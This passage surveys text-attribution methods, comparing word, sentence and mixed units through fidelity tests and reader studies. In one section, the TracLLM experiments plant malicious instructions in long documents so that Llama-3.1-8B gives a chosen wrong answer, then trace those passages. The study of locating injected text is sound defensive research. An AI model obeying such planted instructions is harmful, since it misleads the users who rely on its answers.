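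The argument by Hase and colleagues about random starting values gave a reason to expect otherwise, since it implies that two trained classifiers should agree more when the altered texts are more natural. But Zafar and colleagues replaced removed tokens with the unknown-word token, so removing a sentence probably left a long run of placeholders instead of a shorter normal text. Their experiment is therefore a weak test of the argument, and repeating it while deleting the removed tokens would test it better.

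The reversal on Wikipedia articles also changes with the scoring method. For BERT, sentences were 25 points behind tokens with direct scoring and 5 points ahead with indirect scoring. One possible reason is that a promotional tone runs through many sentences, so removing any one of them has little effect and the ranking depends on small differences between the classifiers. Zafar and colleagues don't test this explanation.

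Summing gradient-based token scores into sentence scores increased the agreement between trained classifiers' explanations in eight of twelve cases, but it also increased the agreement between trained and untrained classifiers' explanations in ten of twelve. Coarser units seem to have made explanations more alike whether or not they should have been.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still computes sentence scores indirectly, by averaging token scores, though it acknowledges that perturbation methods can remove sentences directly. Averaging prevents long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long, but it also lowers the score of a sentence with one decisive word and many neutral ones.

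### A test that favors tokens

QUACKIE rewards a method for finding a sentence, while another fidelity test rewards it for finding a small amount of text. This test removes units in descending order of score until the predicted class changes, then records the percentage of the text's tokens removed. Zafar and colleagues call this percentage infidelity, and lower values are better. The table gives the ranges over the four models.

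| Data | Tokens | Sentences, direct scoring | Sentences, indirect scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 15–28% | 61–65% | 68–72% |
| Medical abstracts | 17–25% | 55–59% | 62–64% |
| Wikipedia articles | 31–39% | 50–58% | 65–72% |

Token explanations changed the prediction after removing far less text. This is partly a result of how the measure works, because tokens can be removed without their neutral neighbors, while removing a sentence removes all of its words. Removing scattered tokens also damages grammar, which may change the prediction by itself. In the earlier study, Zafar and colleagues found that even when the classifier's final layers were untrained, changing the prediction required removing only about half as many tokens with SHAP scores as with random scores. Changing the prediction by removing few tokens therefore doesn't prove that the scores reflect what the classifier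 learned.

The comparison is fairer within the sentence columns because both kinds of score rank the same units. There, direct scoring needed less removal for every model and dataset. This supports removing whole sentences when an analyst wants sentence scores. However, the test also removes whole sentences, so it may favor direct scoring, as the results in *Double Trouble* suggest.

The better unit can also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares words and sentences for tracing a language model's output back to earlier parts of a conversation. Sentences worked better for two attention-based methods, partly because averaging over a sentence dampens the high attention that punctuation and special tokens often receive. Words worked better for a third method, AttnTrace, where using them raised the share of correct sources found by 28 percentage points on one benchmark.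 The comparison covers only 20 conversations and one model with eight billion parameters, and it tests text generation, not classification.

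## Studies with human readers

Experiments with readers can show whether an explanation helps the person who reads it, which deleting text and rerunning the classifier cannot. Some experiments test whether readers label a text correctly, others whether they can predict the classifier's output, and others whether they understand the scores as intended. An explanation that succeeds on one of these measures can fail on another.

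### The "worst villain" example

Rychener and colleagues compare LIME and GUTEK explanations of a negative prediction for a movie review. LIME highlights only the word "worst", which a reader can take in at a glance. GUTEK highlights the whole sentence containing it, which shows that "worst" describes the villain rather than the screenplay or story line.

That context helps a reader judge the review, but it is less useful for predicting how the classifier will treat other reviews, because the sentence's score doesn't isolate the effect of "worst".

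The context can even mislead a reader about the classifier, here a random forest using TF-IDF values. Its features didn't show which noun "worst" described unless they included word pairs. A reader could therefore understand the review correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the classifier reacted to the villain. Rychener and colleagues didn't test these explanations on readers, and they expect the better choice to depend on the application.

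### Labeling texts with highlighted words or sentences

Zafar and colleagues compared words and sentences in an experiment with paid crowd workers, whom they randomly assigned to see no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The workers labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, or passages from Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral.

The highlights marked the parts of the text with the highest scores for a BERT classifier, up to 10% of the text. When a sentence exceeded this limit, the researchers highlighted only part of it, so that word and sentence highlights covered the same amount of text. An average review in the dataset has 232 words in ten sentences, so 10% is about one sentence, or 23 scattered words.

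The workers had to give the true label, not the classifier's prediction. Zafar and colleagues reasoned that the two rarely differ for such accurate classifiers, and that in practice people often use explanations while labeling texts themselves.

Each worker labeled 50 texts, for a total of 2,150 judgments on reviews and 1,950 on Wikipedia passages. The times in the table are averages per text.

| Texts | Measure | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
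|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| | Seconds per text | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| | Information rate (bits per second) | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia | Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | Seconds per text | 46 | 63 | 41 |
| | Information rate (bits per second) | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

The information rate combines accuracy and speed. It is the mutual information between a worker's answers and the true labels, which measures how much the answers reveal about the labels, divided by the average time per text. For two equally common classes and an accuracy of *a* on each, the mutual information in bits is

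$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

This measure gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. It gives 0.035 for an accuracy of 0.61 and 0.066 for 0.65, so a difference of four points near chance nearly doubles the information. This explains much of the increase of over 150% in information rate that Zafar and colleagues report for sentences over words on Wikipedia, and the rest comes from the shorter time.

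Zafar and colleagues' tests don't support their claim that sentences have a significant advantage. Because they planned three pairwise comparisons, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The comparison of words and sentences gave *p* = 0.03 for reviews and *p* = 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold. On Wikipedia, the differences in accuracy among all three groups weren't significant either (*p* = 0.19).

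Even these *p*-values may be too low. The tests treat every judgment as independent, but the 2,150 judgments on reviews came from only about 43 people, and some people are better at the task than others. The difference in time on Wikipedia is also uncertain, since it is only about twice its standard error, with 12 people in the word group and 15 in the sentence group.

Highlighting words had the clearest effect, lowering people's accuracy at labeling reviews by seven points compared with no highlights. This drop accounts for most of the significant overall result for reviews (*p* = 0.001). With highlighted sentences, accuracy was three points lower than with none, so readers did best without any explanation. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help only when a task is difficult. The Wikipedia task was difficult for people, but even with highlighted sentences they were right only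 65% of the time, compared with 94% for the classifier on its test articles.

The experiment also had no group that saw randomly chosen highlights. Readers may have done better with sentences because the scores picked out useful sentences, or only because one continuous highlight is less distracting than many scattered ones.

Words had done better than sentences when the same researchers measured how much text had to be removed to change the prediction. One of their examples, a negative review whose important words are spread over many sentences, suggests why the two results can differ. A reader may need only one of those sentences to recognize the review as negative, but changing the prediction could require removing nearly all of them.

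### Predicting the classifier's output

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested both words and short phrases. They explained convolutional networks, which detect short word sequences. One network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another assigned scientific abstracts to computer science, mathematics or physics.

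In one task, participants saw only the three highest-scoring pieces of a text and guessed its class. A guess that matched the network's prediction earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong guesses lost the same amounts, and "no preference" scored 0. The network had misclassified half of the texts, so knowing the true class was not enough to score well.

The pieces were single words or phrases of two to four words. The table gives the average scores for LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, which is similar to LRP and compares the text with a blank input.

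| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, phrases | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.69 | – | 0.70 | – |

Phrases scored higher than words in every comparison, but three phrases contain two to four times as much text as three words. On abstracts, switching from words to phrases raised the score by 0.22 for random choice, 0.18 for LRP and 0.12 for DeepLIFT, so the extra text alone could explain the improvement there.

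LIME with single words scored highest, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice between words and phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni didn't test LIME with phrases. They scored phrases for LRP and DeepLIFT by adding up word scores.

Another task used predictions the network was unsure about. Participants saw the prediction, its probability and the evidence for and against it, and had to guess the true class without seeing the text. With LIME's words on reviews, the average score was 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, which suggests that people mostly accepted its prediction. An explanation that makes a classifier's output easy to guess can thus do little to help people find its mistakes. Phrases did help in one case, LRP on abstracts, where the score was 0.17 with phrases and −0.06 with words.

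Some participants also marked down evidence that was highlighted in a strange way, such as "greedy algorithm. In this paper, we", which spans two sentences. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend considering syntax when choosing what to highlight.

A harder test is whether readers can predict a classifier's output for new texts without seeing explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time. Participants practiced on 20 reviews, with or without highlights, and were tested on 10 others without highlights. For each review, they guessed the classifier's prediction and then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence.

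None of the explanations clearly improved the guesses. For a linear classifier, people guessed correctly 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% of the time if they had seen its word weights. The weights did help with editing, where people lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points on average with them and 5.9 without.

Arora and colleagues found that word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT improved readers' edits to the reviews, but highlights from LIME and a gradient method applied to BERT didn't. Unlike local scores, these weights are the same in every review, so readers can apply them to new ones. Sentence scores may be even harder to reuse than local word scores, because the same sentence rarely appears in another review, but Arora and colleagues didn't test sentences.

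### Language models in place of readers

Recent studies often use a language model as the reader because experiments with people are expensive. Hong and Roth (2026) compared sentences and tokens this way in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They explained models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage and a model's answer to one question, then predicted the model's answer to the other.

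The explanation was either the sentence or the token behind the first answer that scored highest under MExGen, a perturbation method for models that generate text. Naming the sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while naming the token changed it by −1.1 to +0.6 points.

A sentence contains much more text than a token, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between phrases and words. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because naming both the top sentence and its top token gave gains of only 8 to 9 points, less than naming the sentence alone. GPT-5-mini also had the full passage in every condition, so the explanations only pointed to text it already had.

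Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give a reason not to treat such results as evidence about people. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names, before seeing any examples or explanations, so the language models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

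Adding LIME's word scores improved Qwen-3.5-9B's results only slightly, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't show the same gains from explanations as the other models. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing from the text alone worked less well.

People can also predict a classifier's output by labeling the text themselves. In the experiment by Zafar and colleagues, unaided readers labeled 87% of the reviews correctly, and the classifier was right on 92% of its test reviews. If the readers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, their labels would match its output about 81% of the time. A study of how well people predict a classifier therefore needs a group that sees no explanations and enough texts that the classifier gets wrong.

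### How readers misread word scores

Readers can also misjudge the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words shaded in red, with deeper red for higher scores. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate which features of the word and sentence, other than the color, affected the ratings.

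In the first experiment, 50 participants each rated words in 150 English review sentences. The second had 25 participants and used German sentences with a fact-checking task. Both used random scores, so color was not systematically related to a word's meaning or length. The third had 60 participants and used real scores from a gradient method on English reviews.

| Feature that affected the ratings | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, gradient scores |
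|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's color in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalization | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |

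Word length was the only factor that affected importance ratings in all three experiments. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words look more important because their colored area is larger. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated how important the words were to them personally.

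These distortions were small compared with the effect of color. In the first experiment, the *F* statistic, which measures the strength of evidence for an effect, was 729 for color, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for positive or negative meaning. Readers thus generally understood which words had high scores, but could misjudge words with similar scores.

In the third experiment, Schuff and colleagues also showed the scores as bars above the words instead of as colors. This removed the effect of word length, because every word had a bar of the same width. Adjusting the colors to compensate for the expected errors removed the effect of how many sentences readers had already seen, but replaced the word-length distortion with a different one.

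Subword tokens, phrases and sentences vary in length much more than words do. If the size of the colored area misleads readers, a long sentence could look more important than a short one with the same score, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether readers combine neighboring words

One participant in the first experiment objected to rating "it" in "took care of it", because the word means little outside the phrase. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people read the scores of words in a phrase together. For example, in a sentence about New York, a high score for "New" might make "York" seem more important.

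Two experiments used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. One used random scores, with 64 participants in the analysis, and the other used SHAP scores, with 36 participants. Two neighboring words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and were among the most strongly associated pairs in a large collection of text. The table shows the evidence that the difference in color between a word and its neighbor affected the word's rating.

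| Source of the effect | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left neighbor, same phrase | *F* = 0.51, *p* = 0.038 | *F* = 0.00, *p* = 0.49 |
| Left neighbor, no phrase | *F* = 1.50, *p* = 0.002 | *F* = 0.00, *p* = 0.37 |
| Right neighbor, same phrase | *F* = 0.00, *p* = 0.578 | *F* = 1.09, *p* = 0.01 |
| Right neighbor, no phrase | *F* = 0.47, *p* = 0.049 | *F* = 0.20, *p* = 0.06 |
| The word's own color | *F* = 580.89, *p* < 0.0001 | *F* = 18.85, *p* < 0.0001 |

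With random scores, readers rated a moderately colored word closer to the color of its left neighbor when both were in the same phrase. Neighbors outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a deeper red one. With SHAP scores, only a right neighbor in the same phrase had a significant effect, moving some ratings toward its color and others away from it.

The evidence that people combine words in a phrase is weak. The results of the two experiments differ on which neighbor matters. Correcting for the four tests in each experiment would also lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the *p*-value of 0.038 for "New" and "York" in the first experiment doesn't meet it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighboring words are related, whereas random scores are not.

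They question whether explanations should keep showing scores for single words. But every participant saw each word colored separately, so the experiments don't show that people would understand phrase scores better. Testing this would require a group that sees "New York" in a single color, with one score for the whole phrase.

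## Tests on long documents and prompts

Perturbation explanations of long documents take a lot of computation because the number of queries, or runs of the model on altered texts, grows with the number of units. Suppose a document has 60 sentences of 20 words each, or 1,200 word positions, and a program makes ten queries per unit. Scoring the sentences takes 600 queries, and scoring the words takes 12,000. LIME's default of 5,000 samples is about 83 per sentence but only about four per word.

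Ten queries per word is a modest number. Dhaubhadel and colleagues' estimate for pathology reports works out to about 17 samples per token in the longest reports.

A coarse-to-fine search needs far fewer queries. The program first scores the 60 sentences with 600 queries, then splits only the three most influential ones into words. This leaves 57 whole sentences and 60 words, or 117 mixed units, which take another 1,170 queries. The total of 1,770 is about 15% of the number needed to score every word. This method assumes that every word that matters is in a sentence that scores highly as a whole.

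Some classifiers also limit input length. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a BERT classifier would normally process only about the first third of a 1,200-word document. Deleting an early sentence then moves later text inside the limit, so the sentence's score includes the effect of that added text. Masking every token of the sentence avoids this because the later text doesn't move.

### Splitting only the influential sentences

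MExGen, the method behind the explanations that Hong and Roth gave to GPT-5-mini, is a coarse-to-fine search. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed it for models that summarize documents or answer questions about them. The output of such a model is a text, so MExGen first needs a number to explain. One choice is the average log probability of the original output,

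$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x),$$

where *x* is the altered input, *ℓ* is the number of tokens in the original output and *y<sub>t</sub>* is its token number *t*. A classifier's label is the simplest case. With *ℓ* = 1, the formula gives the log probability of the predicted class, and the rest of the method works in the same way. For models that return only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original one.

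The search then has four steps:

1. A language-processing library splits the document into sentences.
2. MExGen scores every sentence.
3. It scales the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and selects sentences whose score exceeds a threshold in size. In the summarization experiments, the threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, and MExGen selected at most three sentences. For questions about short passages, it selected only the top one.
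4. It splits the selected sentences into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores all the units again.

MExGen finds phrases with a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It starts at the root, usually the main verb, makes each branch of up to ten words a phrase, and divides longer branches in the same way. A second pass joins some of the fragments, such as the parts of a noun phrase.

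Grammatical phrases can separate a negation from the word it negates. In "The script is not good", "not" and "good" are separate branches of "is", so the first pass puts them in different phrases. The second pass determines whether they end up together.

MExGen can score units with a restricted version of LIME, called C-LIME, or with a local version of the Shapley value. C-LIME makes ten queries per unit and removes at most three units at a time. It weights the samples so that each number of missing units gets the same total weight, and it fits the linear surrogate without a penalty on large coefficients. In the 60-sentence document, C-LIME removes at most 5% of the sentences in each sample, whereas LIME's own sampling would remove about half on average.

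The local Shapley variant considers only a unit's nearest neighbors, two on each side. It measures the effect of removing the unit when none, one or two of these neighbors are already missing. Many of the altered texts can be reused for several units. If the program runs each text only once, the 60 sentences take 519 queries, or about nine per sentence. Exact Shapley values would take 2<sup>60</sup> queries, more than 10<sup>18</sup>.

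SHAP's partition method also works from large pieces to small ones, but it uses clusters of tokens arranged in a tree. It splits clusters until it reaches its query limit, and all tokens in an unsplit cluster get the same score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who compared the partition method with MExGen, found no paper that describes the partition method.

For example, suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.1 for "The script is not good.", 0.9 for "The camerawork is good." and 0.5 for the review with both sentences. Adding the first sentence lowers the output by 0.4, whether or not the second is present. If the queries then run out, each of the first sentence's six tokens gets −0.4/6, or about −0.07, so "The" has the same score as "not". A plot of these scores would look like a token-level explanation, although the program removed only whole sentences.

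### Results with mixed units

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the methods on 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions about short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. They removed units in order of their score per token until 20% of the tokens were gone, and recorded how far the output measure fell. The table gives the area under this curve, where higher is better. Only values in the same row are comparable.

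| Texts and model | SHAP partition | Leave-one-out | Local Shapley | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Every method except SHAP's partition method used MExGen's mixed units. C-LIME and local Shapley beat the partition method in every row, though it had about as many queries as the more query-intensive of the two. Their advantage was large for DistilBart and small for the other models. With Flan-UL2, leave-one-out did worse than the partition method despite using mixed units, so the units alone don't explain MExGen's lead.

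C-LIME and Captum's version of LIME scored the same sentences and phrases for DistilBart on XSUM, so comparing them separates the effect of sampling from that of the units. C-LIME identified more influential units, which supports removing only a few at a time. But the test stops scoring once a fifth of the text has been removed, so it resembles C-LIME's samples more than LIME's.

The experiments show that MExGen finds influential text, but not how much it misses, because they didn't compare mixed units with a full set of word scores for the same documents.

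In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company compared explanations of news summaries. They judged that C-LIME explained how the model had produced the summary better than local Shapley did (*p* = 0.011), but there was no significant difference between C-LIME and SHAP's partition method. Of the participants, 56.2% preferred mixed units and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, which is also not a significant difference. Participants had no way to check what the model had used, so the survey measured their impressions.

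### How many queries sentences need

The number of queries doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of units. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's statements back to sentences in the text it received. It creates altered texts in which each sentence has a 50% chance of remaining, records the log odds of the original statement for each one, and fits a linear surrogate with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

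In one example, 32 queries were enough for ContextCite to estimate the effect of each sentence in a 98-sentence context. Ordinary linear regression would need at least 98 queries, one per coefficient. ContextCite needed fewer because only two sentences had much effect. According to the theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, the required number of queries grows like *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of units and *k* is the number that matter.

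Going from 60 sentences to 1,200 words multiplies *d* by 20 but log *d* by only 1.7, so scoring words would take less than twice as many queries if the same number of units mattered at both levels. But usually more words than sentences matter, because a relevant sentence contains several relevant words.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 queries on news articles, Wikipedia articles and sets of short documents. These inputs averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. They measured how far the log probability of a statement fell after they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out using 32 queries.

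Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as units on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. The word scores again matched or beat the alternatives, but they predicted the effects of random deletions less well than sentence scores had on the other datasets. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words may interact more strongly than sentences. The datasets also contained different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

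Removing whole sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, the text is still grammatical, but "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

Rezaee and colleagues used far more queries in their sentence-level version of LIME, up to 1,000 for each prompt. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so this was up to about 67 queries per sentence. They compared LIME with their own method, which trains a separate network on 20,000 outputs of the model and then explains new prompts without further queries.

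In one test, Rezaee and colleagues had a language model write a short biography from facts such as "The debutyear is 1993." They used an explanation to select the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The model then wrote one new biography from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining facts. A second model estimated how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence, and the explanation's score was the difference between the two estimates.

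| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' trained network | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words between facts and biography | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME and the trained network both used only the text that the model returned, and LIME did slightly better. For Llama, a version of LIME with access to token probabilities scored 0.149. These differences are hard to interpret because the score also tends to favor methods that select more facts. Selecting more facts leaves more information in the first text and less in the second.

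The trained network requires fewer total queries than LIME after 20 prompts if LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt. If ten queries per sentence were enough, LIME would need only 150 per prompt, and the network would require fewer in total after about 133 prompts. The experiment doesn't show how LIME's scores change with fewer queries.

### Details inside a sentence

A score for a long sentence may not show which part mattered. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that recommends a medication. A user may want separate evidence for "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity", because one concerns a benefit and the other a risk. A single source sentence could obscure this difference or provide evidence for only one of them.

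Word scores can pick out details within a sentence. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words in a football report, and the highest-scoring word was "26", the length of a field goal in yards. A score for the whole sentence would not have distinguished the number from the kicker's name.

TokenShapley finds details without removing any text. For each token in the source document, it stores a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the model's response, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before that token, then computes Shapley values for a vote among the tokens that followed those passages. Only source tokens identical to the response token can get a positive score.

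The method therefore suits names, dates and numbers that a model copies from a document. It usually can't explain a classifier's label, because a classifier can label a review positive even if the review doesn't contain the word "positive". It also shows where a similar continuation occurs in the source, but not that removing the source would change the output.

In two of Xiao and colleagues' tests, people had marked key words in an answer and the passage each one came from. With Llama-3, TokenShapley chose the right passage for 92.5% of the examples in one dataset and 82.2% in the other, compared with 83.9% and 70.8% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. These results show the value of explaining single words in the *output*, but not whether the method finds the right words in the input, because the correct source is always a whole passage.

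Two other tests compared TokenShapley's token scores, summed for each sentence, with ContextCite's sentence scores. On 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages, each method selected five sentences. TokenShapley's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 queries. On news summaries, removing the sentences TokenShapley selected lowered the log probability of Llama-3's summary by 1.01, while removing ContextCite's selection lowered it by 1.38 with only 64 queries. Finer units had no clear advantage in finding the right sentences, so the argument for using them is the detail they provide.

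### Two sentences that state the same fact

A coarse-to-fine search can fail if a document repeats its evidence. One prompt in the study by Rezaee and colleagues contains both "The name is craig paquette" and "The article title is craig paquette". Deleting either sentence leaves the name in the other, so leave-one-out could give both a score near zero. A search that relied on those scores would split neither sentence.

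MExGen's restricted sampling doesn't solve this problem. The local Shapley variant never removes two sentences together to score one of them unless they are at most two places apart. C-LIME can remove any pair but rarely does. If three of 60 sentences are missing, the probability that a given pair is among them is

$$\frac{3\times 2}{60\times 59}=\frac{1}{590}.$$

Even if all 600 samples had three sentences deleted, only about one would be expected to lack both copies of the evidence. Small deletions keep a text close to the original, but they also make repeated evidence hard to detect because at least one copy usually remains.

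ContextCite's larger deletions reveal more. Suppose *m* sentences state the same fact, and a model outputs 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. One copy affects the output only when all the others are missing, which has probability (1/2)<sup>*m*−1</sup> in ContextCite's samples. With many samples and no penalty, a linear surrogate gives each copy this probability as its score. The score is 1/2 for two copies but only 1/16 for five, for which the Shapley value is 1/5. ContextCite fits log odds and uses a penalty, so its scores would differ, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect a linear surrogate to fail when many sentences repeat the same information.

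Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *TracLLM*. They inserted the same malicious instruction, which told Llama-3.1-8B to give a particular wrong answer, at five random places in long documents. The average document length ranged from 10,600 to 18,400 words across the three datasets. Each explanation method scored passages of 100 words and selected five. The table shows the share of selected passages that contained part of an instruction, as a range over the datasets. The times are averages per document for the MuSiQue dataset.

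| Method | Correct passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 68–79% | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 queries | 72–90% | 411 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 93–98% | 1,876 |
| Keeping one passage at a time | 94–98% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the other four copies remained whenever it removed one. Keeping a single passage and removing everything else worked very well, since any one copy was enough to produce the wrong answer. This method fails when passages affect the output only in combination. In another experiment, one planted passage gave Bob's favorite phrase and another told GPT-4o-mini to output it. Keeping one passage at a time found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

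TracLLM is a coarse-to-fine search that scores groups of passages. To find five passages among 200, it starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and scores the halves, repeating this until each group is a single passage. This takes at most six rounds and 58 group scores, instead of 200 passage scores. With 20 random orders per round, computing the Shapley values takes up to about 1,160 queries instead of 4,000.

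TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the effects from different orders, whereas an ordinary Shapley estimate averages all of them. When five copies of an instruction are present, each copy comes before the others in about a fifth of the orders and has no effect in the rest. Averaging only the largest fifth therefore gives each copy a score near 1 instead of 0.2. This makes repeated evidence easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output, and random fluctuations can raise them.

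Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM finds all the responsible passages when any one of them is enough to produce the output, and also when all of them are necessary. If the group scores are exact Shapley values, every group with a responsible passage gets a positive score and every other group gets zero. The search then keeps every group with a responsible passage, as long as it keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible passages. The proof doesn't cover outputs that change gradually or passages that count against the output.

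The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because TracLLM takes the highest of three scores, including one from keeping a single group at a time. The closest comparison is with Shapley values computed from 20 orderings of all the passages, which were about as accurate but took more than four times as long on MuSiQue. Starting with large groups therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly in this test.

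Deleting every occurrence of a word type can also expose repeated evidence if the sentences share a word. If a medical note mentions "diabetes" in both the patient's history and the list of current conditions, this removes both mentions. It helps less if one sentence says "diabetes" and the other says "diabetic", because these are different word types.

### Evidence spread over many sentences

Evidence can also be spread too thinly for any sentence to score highly. Suppose a classifier detects promotional language in a company profile of 60 sentences. The word "leading" occurs in 20 of them, and each occurrence raises the log odds of "promotional" by 0.05. One other sentence mentions an award and raises the log odds by 0.3.

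After scaling, the award sentence has a score of 1 and each sentence with "leading" has a score of 0.17, so with a threshold of 1/3, MExGen splits only the award sentence. But deleting "leading" everywhere lowers the log odds by 1.0, more than three times the effect of deleting the award sentence. If the profile has 500 distinct words, testing each one this way takes 501 queries, including one for the full text. Scoring the sentences at ten queries each takes 600.

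A word-level score for each position wouldn't show the effect as clearly. Each occurrence of "leading" would get 0.05, and an analyst would have to add up the 20 scores to see that the word matters more than the award. In a transformer, the scores also may not sum to the word's total effect.

The tests on prompts provide little evidence about this problem because they mostly involve answers that come from a few sentences. Classifiers can depend on much more of the text. Zafar and colleagues had to remove sentences making up at least half of the text, on average, to change a prediction about the promotional tone of a Wikipedia article. Splitting three sentences of such an article into words would leave most of the evidence unexamined.

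A coarse-to-fine search can also miss influential words when their effects cancel out within a sentence. Suppose "superb" raises a classifier's output by 0.4 and "dreadful" lowers it by 0.4 in "The acting is superb, but the plot is dreadful." The sentence gets a score of 0, so the search would never split it. TracLLM can miss passages in the same way when those with opposite effects fall into one group.

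An analyst can detect some of these failures with one query by deleting all the selected sentences together. If the output hardly changes, the remaining text contains enough evidence for the prediction. Wang and colleagues use this check to find more passages than TracLLM selects at once. If the model still gives the same answer without the selected passages, they run the search again on the rest. With ten planted instructions and five selections per search, this took 2.11 searches on average. It found 80% of the passages that contained part of an instruction, and 93% of its selections were correct.

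This check can't reveal a sentence whose words have effects that cancel out, because removing that sentence doesn't change the output. An analyst can look for such sentences by also splitting a few low-scoring ones into words. In the earlier example, splitting three more sentences of 20 words each raises the number of mixed units from 117 to 174 and the total number of queries from 1,770 to 2,340, which is less than a fifth of the number needed to score every word.
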